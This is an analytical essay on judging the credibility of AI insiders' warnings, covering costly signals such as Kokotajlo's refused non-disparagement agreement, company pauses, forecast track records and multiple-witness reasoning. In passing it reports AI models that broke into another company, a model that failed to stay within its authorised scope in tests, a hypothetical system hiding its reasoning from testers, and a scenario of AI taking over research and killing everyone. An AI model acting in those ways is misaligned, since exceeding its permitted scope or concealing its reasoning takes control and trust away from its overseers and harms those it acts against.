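When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked losing his vested shares by declining to sign its non-disparagement agreement. News outlets estimated that the shares were worth $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. On those estimates, losing them would have left the family with about $300,000 to $350,000.

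Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have done this for publicity. His posts in April didn't mention the agreement or the shares, and he confirmed what he had done in a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May. He explained that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, wasn't sure yet what he would say, and was "a bit scared of media attention". Someone seeking publicity could have written the same thing, but would probably have mentioned the money sooner. Spence points out that people can get an education without thinking of it as a signal, and Kokotajlo's refusal may also have been informative without his intending it to be.

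Even after the refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining OpenAI. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their letter on a "right to warn". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. His one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the employees' agreements might explain the lack of detail.

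Kokotajlo's sacrifice is therefore strong evidence that he meant what he said, but it couldn't show whether he was right about Bing. It also doesn't prove by itself that he was alarmed about AI, since someone who only objected to a lifelong ban on criticism might have refused to sign too. But he had also resigned over the company's conduct, so alarm seems the more likely explanation.

### The price he expected to pay

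In the end, Kokotajlo kept his shares. Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the exit agreements on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested equity. The company later told former employees the same thing, whether or not they had signed the agreements.

The loss he expected when he refused to sign is the right measure of his sincerity, because OpenAI changed its policy only after he had decided. If he thought there was an 80% chance of losing $1.7 million, he accepted an expected loss of $1.36 million, even if he gave up nothing in the end.

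Someone could also argue that the threat had always been empty. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Altman's statement that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity". He also said he hadn't known about the provision, though Vox reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. But Kokotajlo could hardly have relied on the company's leniency. The agreement barred signers from even acknowledging that it existed, and Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, so he had no earlier refusal to learn from.

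A loss that the person didn't expect is poor evidence of sincerity. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla and then faced surveillance and sanctions. AIWI reports that he won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remained unemployed. His losses are good evidence of how whistleblowers can suffer, but they prove his sincerity only to the extent that he expected them.

OpenAI's reversal also made later refusals less informative. Suppose an employee leaving today thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would find a way to take $1 million in vested shares. Refusing to sign then has an expected cost of $100,000, so even an opportunist who values attention at $200,000 would refuse.

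### What changes the price

News stories tend to report the dollar value of the shares someone gave up, but how much that loss matters to them depends on their wealth. Giving up $1 million takes most of what a person with $1.2 million owns, but less than 5% of what a person with $21 million owns. If people care about proportional changes in their wealth, as economists often assume, the loss matters about 37 times as much to the poorer person. Someone with years of vested shares can therefore resign and lose only a small part of their wealth, even if the unvested shares they leave behind are worth a lot.

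An outside offer can cancel almost all of the financial loss. If a new employer replaces $900,000 of a $1 million loss, the real loss is $100,000. Even without an offer, an insider may expect that speaking out will lead to one. Of the six named whistleblowers that AIWI followed in AI and big technology companies, three went on to found organisations, one kept their job and Krupski couldn't find work. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, and two other signatories of the 2024 letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, work at Anthropic. None of this shows that they spoke up to advance their careers, and Ziegler had left OpenAI in 2021, three years before he signed. But each success gives future opportunists more reason to expect that speaking out will help their careers.

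Leaving a company can be less of a sacrifice for someone who holds shares in a rival, because they might profit from a warning that damages only their former employer. A warning about the whole industry is more believable in this respect, because it threatens the value of those shares too. Coxon, who left Anthropic but still owned OpenAI stock, criticised both companies.

Donating shares is harder to interpret. The donor gives up the money but may gain a tax deduction, gratitude or influence over the organisation that receives it. A donor who had always meant to give most of the money away gives up little personally. A donor who has only pledged the shares loses nothing until they honour the pledge or are caught breaking it, and until then they still benefit if the share price rises.

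Some insiders may wait until they can sell their shares before they speak. They then have much less to lose, so the warning is weaker evidence of their sincerity. Waiting is most suspicious when the speaker says disaster could be months away, because the delay used up time that people needed to prepare. But a sincere person who expects trouble in ten years might reasonably stay silent for six months to gain financial security. After the sale, the speaker also has less reason to protect the company's valuation, so listeners have one less bias to worry about.

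An insider's alarm may itself make her shares easier to give up. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI kills everyone before she can spend the money, she should value the shares at about 30% less than a colleague who has no such fear. This brings the case closer to Spence's original condition, in which the signal is easier to send for people who have the quality it is meant to show. It also means that her sacrifice feels smaller to her than it looks to an outsider who assumes she would live to spend the money.

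### What the people who stay are signalling

The fact that far more people stay at AI companies than resign is very weak evidence that the fear isn't real, though sceptics sometimes treat it as proof. Suppose that 90% of alarmed employees and 95% of the others stay in a given year. A listener who thought an employee had a 40% chance of being alarmed should lower that only to about 39% on learning that the employee had stayed.

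The difference is small because an alarmed employee may have good reasons to stay. She may do safety research that would be impossible elsewhere, think that her replacement would care less, or believe that a rival would build the same system more recklessly. Coxon told Axios that this last worry could go too far, and described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". A large salary is also a reason to stay, so an outsider can't tell an employee who stays to make things safer from one who stays for the money.

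Employees' actions while they stay are more informative. Neel Nanda signed the 2024 letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he still leads a research team there. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that insiders should object loudly and sometimes quit in public. He thinks this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear they will struggle to keep and hire talent if staff see them as "the bad guys".

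Employees who object may lose their jobs, however. Wiblin says OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in simultaneous meetings. They said the company gave each of them a different, weak reason. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust but wouldn't say exactly what it was, and the *Wall Street Journal* linked the firings to a leak investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether staff risk their jobs by criticising the company or only by leaking. The researchers' former colleagues presumably can't be sure either. An employee who criticises the company despite that uncertainty gives better evidence of sincerity than one who knows criticism is safe.

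Safety researchers disagree about whether to speak out or keep their influence. A researcher who embarrasses her company may lose the trust of the executives she hopes to persuade. But if everyone who thinks the AI race is reckless keeps quiet for this reason, legislators may conclude that the experts aren't worried. A listener therefore can't use the number of resignations to judge how worried researchers are, and should give more weight to what employees say when they could lose something by saying it.

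Anonymous sources give up less than people who give their names, but they still risk being identified. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had used a custom version of ChatGPT to compare leaked news stories with internal messages and documents, in order to identify employees who had access to the leaked information. If an employee thinks there is a 5% chance of being caught and losing $1 million, speaking to a reporter carries an expected loss of $50,000. Accepting that risk is some evidence of sincerity, though much less than Kokotajlo gave.

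### What companies give up

Companies also try to show that they mean their warnings. Governments face a similar problem when they have to convince each other that a threat or promise is serious. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can do this. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences would punish them for abandoning.

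*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more mechanisms by separating the question of when the sender bears the loss from whether that loss depends on what the sender does later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | An example from CSET |
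|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the outset, whatever happens | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later, if the sender breaks its word | Publicly committing to test models |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, but later actions can offset them | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

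Experiments suggest that people respond to such signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both of Fearon's methods affected how members of the Israeli parliament, and the public, judged a leader's resolve. In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. These experiments tested judgments of resolve, and people might judge an AI company differently, but the results give some reason to doubt that a token sacrifice would persuade anyone.

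In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on its Claude Mythos Preview model but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a policy centre at the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic instead gave access to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. Anthropic cannot recover any sales it lost in the meantime, so they resemble a sunk cost. But it also gained publicity for a model supposedly too capable to sell, and nobody outside the company knows whether the gain was larger than the loss.

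OpenAI's pauses later that year raise the same difficulty. In August, Axios reported that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI can't recover those weeks, but its models had just broken into another company, so it had legal and commercial reasons to pause even if it thought the longer-term danger was small. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI took its security failures seriously than that it feared extinction.

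In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Holding it back costs OpenAI only the extra money it would have earned over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. That loss grows with the delay, but OpenAI can end it at any time by releasing the model. Still, a company that thought the test results were harmless would have had little reason to give up even that much, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI believed them.

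OpenAI also limited its own freedom a little. The Associated Press reported that when OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month, it said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident, so outsiders would struggle to tell if it broke its promise. A promise to wait until a named outside evaluator had approved the safeguards would have constrained it more.

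Even a clear promise binds a company only if breaking it carries a penalty. Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop on its own was a tied-hands signal until the company dropped it in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical newsletter article, notes that the promise was in force when Anthropic was worth $183 billion and gone by the time it was worth $380 billion. The timing doesn't prove that money was the reason, and the newsletter doesn't claim to know Anthropic's intentions. But it illustrates how the temptation to break a promise can grow much faster than the penalty. The penalty here would have come mostly from employees, customers and regulators, and it wasn't large enough to stop Anthropic.

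CSET also warns that several signals from the same sender can contradict each other. Anthropic called for pacing the frontier, for example, but Wiblin reports that it had been privately circulating a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a model's training, and only by establishing an imminent risk. Any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin grants that Anthropic had reason to fear giving a hostile administration more discretion, but a company that wanted someone to be able to stop a reckless developer could have let state attorneys general go to court as well. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the parts of the bill that overrode state law. By Wiblin's account, it had still not offered to let the states halt training.

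## What can a record of past warnings show?

A resignation usually happens once, but someone who gives several warnings over the years leaves a record that listeners can check. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In his model, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information.

Suppose a listener thinks an insider is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. An honest insider always tells the truth, and an opportunist tells it 60% of the time. If the listener checks one statement and finds it true, the probability that the insider is honest rises from 50% to about 63%. After five true statements, it is about 93%. A single false statement reduces it to zero.

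But an opportunist who wants to be trusted later has a reason to behave better than that. If he always tells the truth about small matters, five true statements leave the listener at 50%. Sobel also describes when someone benefits from exploiting a good reputation. Suppose being trusted is worth $10,000 to the opportunist each time he speaks, and he expects to speak 20 more times. He would not risk that $200,000 for a lie worth $50,000, but he would for one worth $1 million. A good record on small matters is therefore least reassuring when the stakes are highest, and few claims have higher stakes than the claim that AI could kill everyone. It is also less reassuring when the speaker doesn't expect to need anyone's trust again.

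### How honest mistakes protect dishonest people

In that example, one false statement exposes the opportunist because honest insiders never make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders whose private information is unreliable. An opportunist can then mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully exposed, since each false statement might have been an honest mistake.

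Suppose an honest insider's information is right 80% of the time. An opportunist has the same information but reports the opposite a quarter of the time, so his statements are true 65% of the time. If seven of a speaker's ten statements turn out to be true, a listener who initially saw a 50% chance that the speaker was honest should lower it to 44%. Even with ten checked statements, more than most AI insiders will ever provide, the listener can hardly tell the two apart.

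The same uncertainty hurts honest insiders, who can't prove that their mistakes were innocent. Benabou and Laroque, writing about financial markets, conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify. The closest equivalent for an AI insider would be a promise not to trade on the effect of the warning.

### Why most insiders have no record

Sharma and Coxon were each known to the public for a single warning, and neither had a history of public predictions to check. Coxon claimed that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, but he gave no date or test for the claim. That means he could still defend it if no system had managed this after three years.

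A warning that people act on can also look false afterwards. If an insider says that a model will help with cyberattacks, and the company fixes the problem before release, no attacks will follow and the insider may seem alarmist. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note on hazard warnings, Mackie (2023) compares this to insurance, because a house that doesn't burn down doesn't show that buying fire cover was a mistake. That is right, but the same reasoning lets someone who was simply wrong claim to have prevented a disaster. To tell the two cases apart, a listener needs to know what the company changed and whether the danger existed beforehand.

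Fear for their reputation may stop some people from warning at all. Research summarised by Ethical Psychology (2024) found that people are more reluctant to warn if others will hold them responsible for being wrong, as happens when they warn alone about a speculative risk. An AI insider with a forecast and no documents is in this position. The summary suggests anonymous warning systems for experts as a remedy, but listeners then couldn't tell which warnings came from the same person, so no expert would build up a record.

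Few individuals have a record of past warnings, so people tend to judge a new warning by the record of the whole group. They remember that "AI people" have warned of danger before and that nothing much happened.

### What false alarms do to an audience

Psychologists have studied this reaction since at least the experiments in Breznitz (1984), *Cry Wolf*. His participants faced the threat of an electric shock and received three warnings over the three minutes before it was due. They could protect themselves at any point before then. Most of those who did so acted immediately after the first warning, so Breznitz ran a further experiment that put participants under time pressure. He studied how false alarms affected both people's fear and their protective behaviour, which can change separately, since someone can stop being frightened by an alarm and still take shelter.

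LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested how the rate of false alarms affects decisions. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer aid advised them when to salt, and LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the aid advised salting. He analysed the choices of 354 people, including a control group that got a forecast but no advice. The table gives the results for those who got advice. The number of missed freezes and the cost of always taking the advice were calculated from his figures.

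| Chance of a freeze that triggered a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost of always obeying | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that people acted as they would have without advice. People trusted the advice more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they followed it least when it gave the fewest, perhaps because it had also missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

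The cheapest advice to follow was wrong 64% of the time. Salting costs a fifth of what an untreated freeze does, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%, and most such nights pass without one. This reasoning applies even more strongly to catastrophes. If a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as the precaution against it, a sensible person warns at a probability of 1%, and nearly all of their warnings could be false alarms. A long record of warnings about disasters that didn't happen is therefore poor evidence of bad judgement unless the speaker had said those disasters were likely.

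Telling people the probability raised compliance more than reducing false alarms did. Among those who got advice triggered at a 20% chance of a freeze, adding the probability raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Moving the trigger from 20% to 30% without giving the probability made no significant difference. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) draw the same conclusion in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. An insider who says "I think there is a 10% chance" probably protects the credibility of future warnings better than one who says "the world is in peril", because people aren't surprised when something with a 10% chance doesn't happen.

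Students playing for a few dollars may behave differently from people whose homes are at risk. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where false alarms made up a larger share of warnings, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between areas) went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Because these figures come from comparing places, some unmeasured difference between the places could account for part of them.

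Survey results are less consistent. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual rate of false alarms didn't predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents didn't know the actual rate, and those who thought it was high were more likely to take shelter. Other survey research has found that the actual rate does matter. Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires* describes a thesis by Mackie which found that Australians were most tired of warnings at the start of the fire season and became less tired of them as it went on. That is hard to explain if each new warning wears people down.

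Repeated false alarms probably reduce people's response, but by less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. LeClerc cites a review of hurricane evacuations in which most people who had left home unnecessarily said they would leave again. Mackie's briefing note adds that one false alarm usually does little damage if people understand why it happened. AI insiders can seldom explain a false alarm, because the explanation may be as confidential as the original evidence.

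### What happened after the GPT-2 warning

It can take decades to find out whether a warning about a technology was right. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which Allan Mazur revisited 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 because many of their outcomes had since become known. Mazur looked for signs visible from the beginning, such as who first raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it. Most AI warnings are too recent to judge this way, but OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 is old enough.

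In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company published a small version and held back the full one, saying that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then, two graduate students had built and released their own copy.

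OpenAI's warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. No wave of harm followed once anyone could download the full model, so the delay can't be what prevented one. But OpenAI had claimed much less than the headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release". It said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was the right decision, and it described the staged release partly as an experiment in how to publish such work. It was wrong, or at least too cautious, about which model would make misuse a serious problem, but it was right about the kind of misuse, since criminals later used more capable language models to write phishing messages and spam.

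The GPT-2 case is a reasonable argument against the companies' 2026 warnings, and a slightly better one against Dario Amodei's, since he was a senior researcher at OpenAI at the time. It has little bearing on Coxon, who had nothing to do with the decision about GPT-2. The case also involves only one model. Someone who warns too early about a series of increasingly capable systems will be wrong about the earlier ones but may be right about the last.

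### Daniel Kokotajlo's dated forecasts

Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI equity to keep his right to criticise the company, is unusual among insiders because he has written down what he expects and when. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. In it he anticipated training runs costing $100 million and models that improve their answers by reasoning at length. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to reshape the internet, which is much harder to judge right or wrong. He wrote the story before he joined OpenAI, so what he got right is evidence of his judgement rather than of access to secret information.

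His group, the AI Futures Project, published his second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings they kill everyone. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of programming ability by the middle of 2025, but the best models scored about 75%. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

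The forecasters graded their own work, and they chose which measures to include and how to combine them. The predictions without numbers left even more to their judgment. Still, they reported that their main figure fell short, and anyone who doubts the grading can repeat it because the predictions were public and dated, whereas nobody can check Sharma's letter this way.

A scenario is also harder to grade fairly than a forecast, because its authors have to choose one date for each event even if they are very unsure. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo himself thought 2028 was a better middle estimate. If the events come in 2029, the story will have been wrong, but his beliefs may have been reasonable.

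### How to score a forecast

A forecast with a date and a probability avoids this problem. The usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an insider says there is an 80% chance that a company will drop a particular safety commitment by the end of the year.

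If the company drops it: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

If the company keeps it: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time, and lower is better. If the insider makes ten forecasts at 80% and eight come true, the average is 0.16. A colleague who put 99% on the same ten events would average about 0.20, because each of the two misses scores nearly 1. The score therefore rewards people for saying how sure they really are.

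### Why the skill transfers only partly

A good record on near-term questions should make a listener take a forecaster's view of catastrophe somewhat more seriously. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if it came, which gives a 10% chance of extinction by that route. If a forecaster with an excellent record on AI progress persuades the listener to raise the first figure to 80%, the chance of extinction rises to 16%. That is a substantial change, but the forecaster's record is not evidence about the 20%. That figure depends on questions such as whether AI systems would want to harm people and whether anyone could stop them, which few forecasts about benchmarks or company revenue test.

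Waiting won't quickly provide a record on the catastrophe itself. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and ten safe years would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Someone who puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, gives a safe decade a probability of 90%, while someone who puts it at 1% gives it 99%. A safe decade would therefore favour the second person by a factor of only 1.1.

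An insider can make a warning more credible by predicting what should happen before the danger arrives. If Coxon thinks AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, he could name a kind of target, a date and a probability. A few such forecasts would test the reasoning behind his fear while there was still time to act on his warning. However, a detailed forecast might reveal something confidential, and he would also need to prove when he wrote it.

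## How much is added when several insiders say the same thing?

Few insiders have published forecasts that anyone could score for accuracy, so listeners often judge warnings by how many insiders agree. Three Anthropic researchers speaking on one night seem more convincing than one, and a letter with more than 1,100 signatures seems even more convincing. How much credibility each extra person adds depends mostly on whether they reached their view independently.

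### One rumour or three observations

In the example from the first section, an insider warns with probability 60% if a danger is real and 20% if it is not, and a single warning raises a listener's estimate from 10% to 25%. Now suppose that three insiders warn, and that each studied the systems without the others. The chance that all three would do so is:

If the danger is real: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%

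If it is not: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

The first figure is 27 times the second, so the odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 27:9, or 3:1. The listener should put the probability of danger at 75%.

Multiplying the chances like this is correct only if the insiders are independent, meaning that once the listener knows whether the danger is real, learning that one insider warned doesn't make a warning from another more likely. At the opposite extreme, one insider starts a rumour and the other two always repeat it. All three then warn 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it is not. The ratio is still 3, so the estimate stays at 25%.

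A listener usually doesn't know which of these has happened. If there is an even chance that the three share a common source, the chance of hearing three warnings is the average of the two cases:

If the danger is real: ½ × 60% + ½ × 21.6% = 40.8%

If it is not: ½ × 20% + ½ × 0.8% = 10.4%

The ratio is about 3.9, which brings the estimate to about 30%. That is much closer to 25% than to 75% because hearing three warnings makes a common source more likely. In 1,000 such situations, all three insiders would warn in about 134, and in 120 of those they would be repeating one another.

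| Insiders who all warn | Independent | One common source | Even chance of a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| 5 | 96% | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 25% | 25% |

In the last column, ten warnings are slightly weaker evidence than two. Ten people working separately would rarely all reach the same conclusion, even if it were true, so their agreement suggests that they got it from the same place. Ruling out a common source therefore strengthens the evidence far more than finding an eleventh person who agrees. Even a 10% chance of a common source would lower the 75% for three insiders to 51%.

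Finding that several insiders rely on the same source is no reason to lower the estimate below 25%, since the source may still be good. Colleagues who have read the same test report can show that the first speaker didn't make up the claim, much as Hubinger and Marks did for Coxon's account of their fears. In the first section's example, ruling out insincerity raised the estimate from 25% to 31%. But if everyone has misread the report in the same way, hearing from more colleagues can't raise the estimate further.

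### Agreement between unreliable witnesses

Several witnesses can together make a story believable even if none of them is very trustworthy. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model each witness as either reliable or giving reports unrelated to the truth, and the listener doesn't know which. When such witnesses agree, the listener has reason to trust both the story and the witnesses.

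Suppose everyone accepts that a company skipped the safety tests on exactly one of its last 20 models, but outsiders don't know which. Each insider has a 50% chance of knowing, and otherwise names a model at random. If one insider names a model, the probability that it is the right one rises from 5% to about 53%. If a second insider names the same model without having spoken to the first, it rises to 96%. The probability that the first insider knew also rises, from 50% to 91%.

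The second insider adds so much because two people who were guessing would name the same model only one time in 20, whereas two people guessing whether the company was careless would agree half the time. So when two insiders separately give the same odd detail, their agreement is much stronger evidence than when both call the company careless. Their agreement adds very little if they compared notes beforehand, since they would then name the same model even if neither of them knew.

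Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), stresses that agreement adds credibility only if each witness has some credibility alone and their reports are independent. If a thousand insiders were just as likely to warn without a danger as with one, their warnings would leave the listener's estimate at 10%. Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann, also proved that no general measure of how well statements fit together can guarantee that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true, so a listener shouldn't believe several insiders just because their accounts fit together.

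### When accusers depend on each other

The witnesses in these examples simply report, but real insiders decide whether to speak partly by guessing what their colleagues will do. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, show how this can ruin the evidence. In their model, a person in power has several opportunities to commit an offence, each observed by a different witness. Witnesses who accuse him risk retaliation if the judge acquits him, and some want him convicted for private reasons, such as a grudge. The judge weighs the accusations together and convicts if the accused seems likely enough to have committed at least one offence.

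If the punishment is heavy enough, accusations from several witnesses become almost worthless as evidence. Suppose there are two witnesses. If one accusation were enough to convict, a potential offender would never dare to offend. But a judge who understood this would disbelieve every accusation and never convict, which is a contradiction, so conviction must require both accusations. One offence is then much safer for the offender than two, so he commits at most one. A witness who has seen an offence can therefore infer that the other has probably seen nothing. She expects to be the only accuser and to suffer for it, so she is tempted to keep quiet. A witness who has seen nothing thinks it more likely that the other has seen an offence, so a false accusation looks safer to him than it otherwise would. Adding more witnesses makes even unanimous accusations less incriminating.

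Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, compare this with judging each offence separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a defendant committed each of two offences, and the two are independent. The chance that he committed at least one is 96%. A judge who requires 90% would convict him if the charges were combined, but acquit him if they were judged separately. The separate rule makes offences rare, even though this acquittal looks like a mistake. It gives a defendant no reason to stop at one offence, so witnesses learn nothing about each other from what they saw. They also no longer need each other's support, so their reports become informative and deter offences.

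Some of this applies to AI companies. Insiders fear retaliation, especially if nobody backs them up, and audiences pay attention to the number of accusers. A company that wanted to hide misconduct might also make sure that no two employees saw the same incident. But the public can't convict a company, and the penalties that follow a warning have seldom been heavy enough to produce the behaviour in the model. The result also depends on one witness's observation making another's less likely. When the warning is about an AI system's capabilities, one observation usually makes another more likely. If a system hides its reasoning in one team's tests, other teams are more likely to see it do the same.

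The model is therefore more useful for claims of misconduct than for claims about what AI can do, and it hardly applies to forecasts. If four employees each report that a company skipped a different test, a listener could reasonably combine the claims when deciding whether an audit is worthwhile. To decide whether the company skipped a particular test, the listener would need to look at the evidence for that test.

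### Who speaks first

The timing of an accusation also affects how credible it is. *Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2018) studies accusations of sexual misconduct, which often lack hard evidence. In its model, true victims and false accusers stand to gain and lose exactly the same amounts, and differ only in what they expect. Because offenders tend to repeat their crimes, a true victim thinks it more likely than a false accuser does that someone else could back her up.

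Suppose, as a simplified example, that the authorities act only if two people come forward. An accuser gains 10 if the authorities act and loses 4 by accusing. A true victim who speaks first sees a 60% chance that a second accuser will follow, while a false accuser sees a 20% chance.

True victim: 0.6 × 10 − 4 = a gain of 2

False accuser: 0.2 × 10 − 4 = a loss of 2

In this example, only the true victim is willing to accuse first. Once somebody else has spoken, either the true victim or the false accuser would gain 6 by joining in. In the full model, speaking hurts some people more than others, so some false accusers also go first. Lee and Suen still conclude that the public is right to give less credence to people who wait for another accusation.

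Callisto is a reporting system that holds an accusation back until a second person accuses the same individual. Two accusations made through it deserve less credence than two made openly, presumably because neither person had to risk being the only accuser. A joint letter has the same weakness if the organisers collect the names privately and publish them together.

An insider who invents an alarming test result knows that colleagues won't be able to confirm it, so going first with a specific claim is some evidence that the claim is true. Going first with a forecast is much weaker evidence, because colleagues may sincerely share a mistaken fear. Coxon spoke before the colleagues who supported him, but he already knew that many of them shared his fear, so he could expect their support whether or not the fear was justified.

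AI insiders also have innocent reasons for delay. Lee and Suen point out that accusers can have much less to lose by speaking after they have left the employer. So it would be unfair to treat Zarkesh, who published a letter months after leaving Anthropic, as an opportunist because of the delay alone.

### Thirteen signatures in 2024

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, had only 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda was the only current employee of any of the companies to give his name.

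The signatories listed dangers from misinformation to human extinction, but noted that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged them. Their new testimony was that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" and that some of them feared retaliation. They knew this firsthand, and the OpenAI exit documents that Vox had reported on in May supported their account. Given that evidence, the number of signatures added little. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously, which also suggests that the fear of retaliation was real.

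The letter's 13 signatories asked companies for four commitments: to stop using agreements to prevent criticism about risk; to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation; to let staff voice concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets; and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information after other routes had failed. Someone could support all four and still think catastrophe very unlikely, so the signatures don't amount to 13 separate estimates of the danger. Three eminent researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, which added their expertise but no further view from inside OpenAI.

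### More than a thousand signatures in 2026

Two years later, far more people signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. akrolsmir's copy of the list of signatories (2026), saved that day, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

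A count of signatures means little without the number of people who could have signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures that evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
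| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The other insiders' silence can matter a great deal. On the 60% and 20% figures, each insider who stays silent halves the odds of danger. Suppose three of eight equally well-placed insiders warned independently, and the other five were free to speak but didn't. The three warnings would multiply the odds by 27, and the five silences would divide them by 32. A listener who started at 10% would end up at about 9%, compared with 75% if they had heard only from the three.

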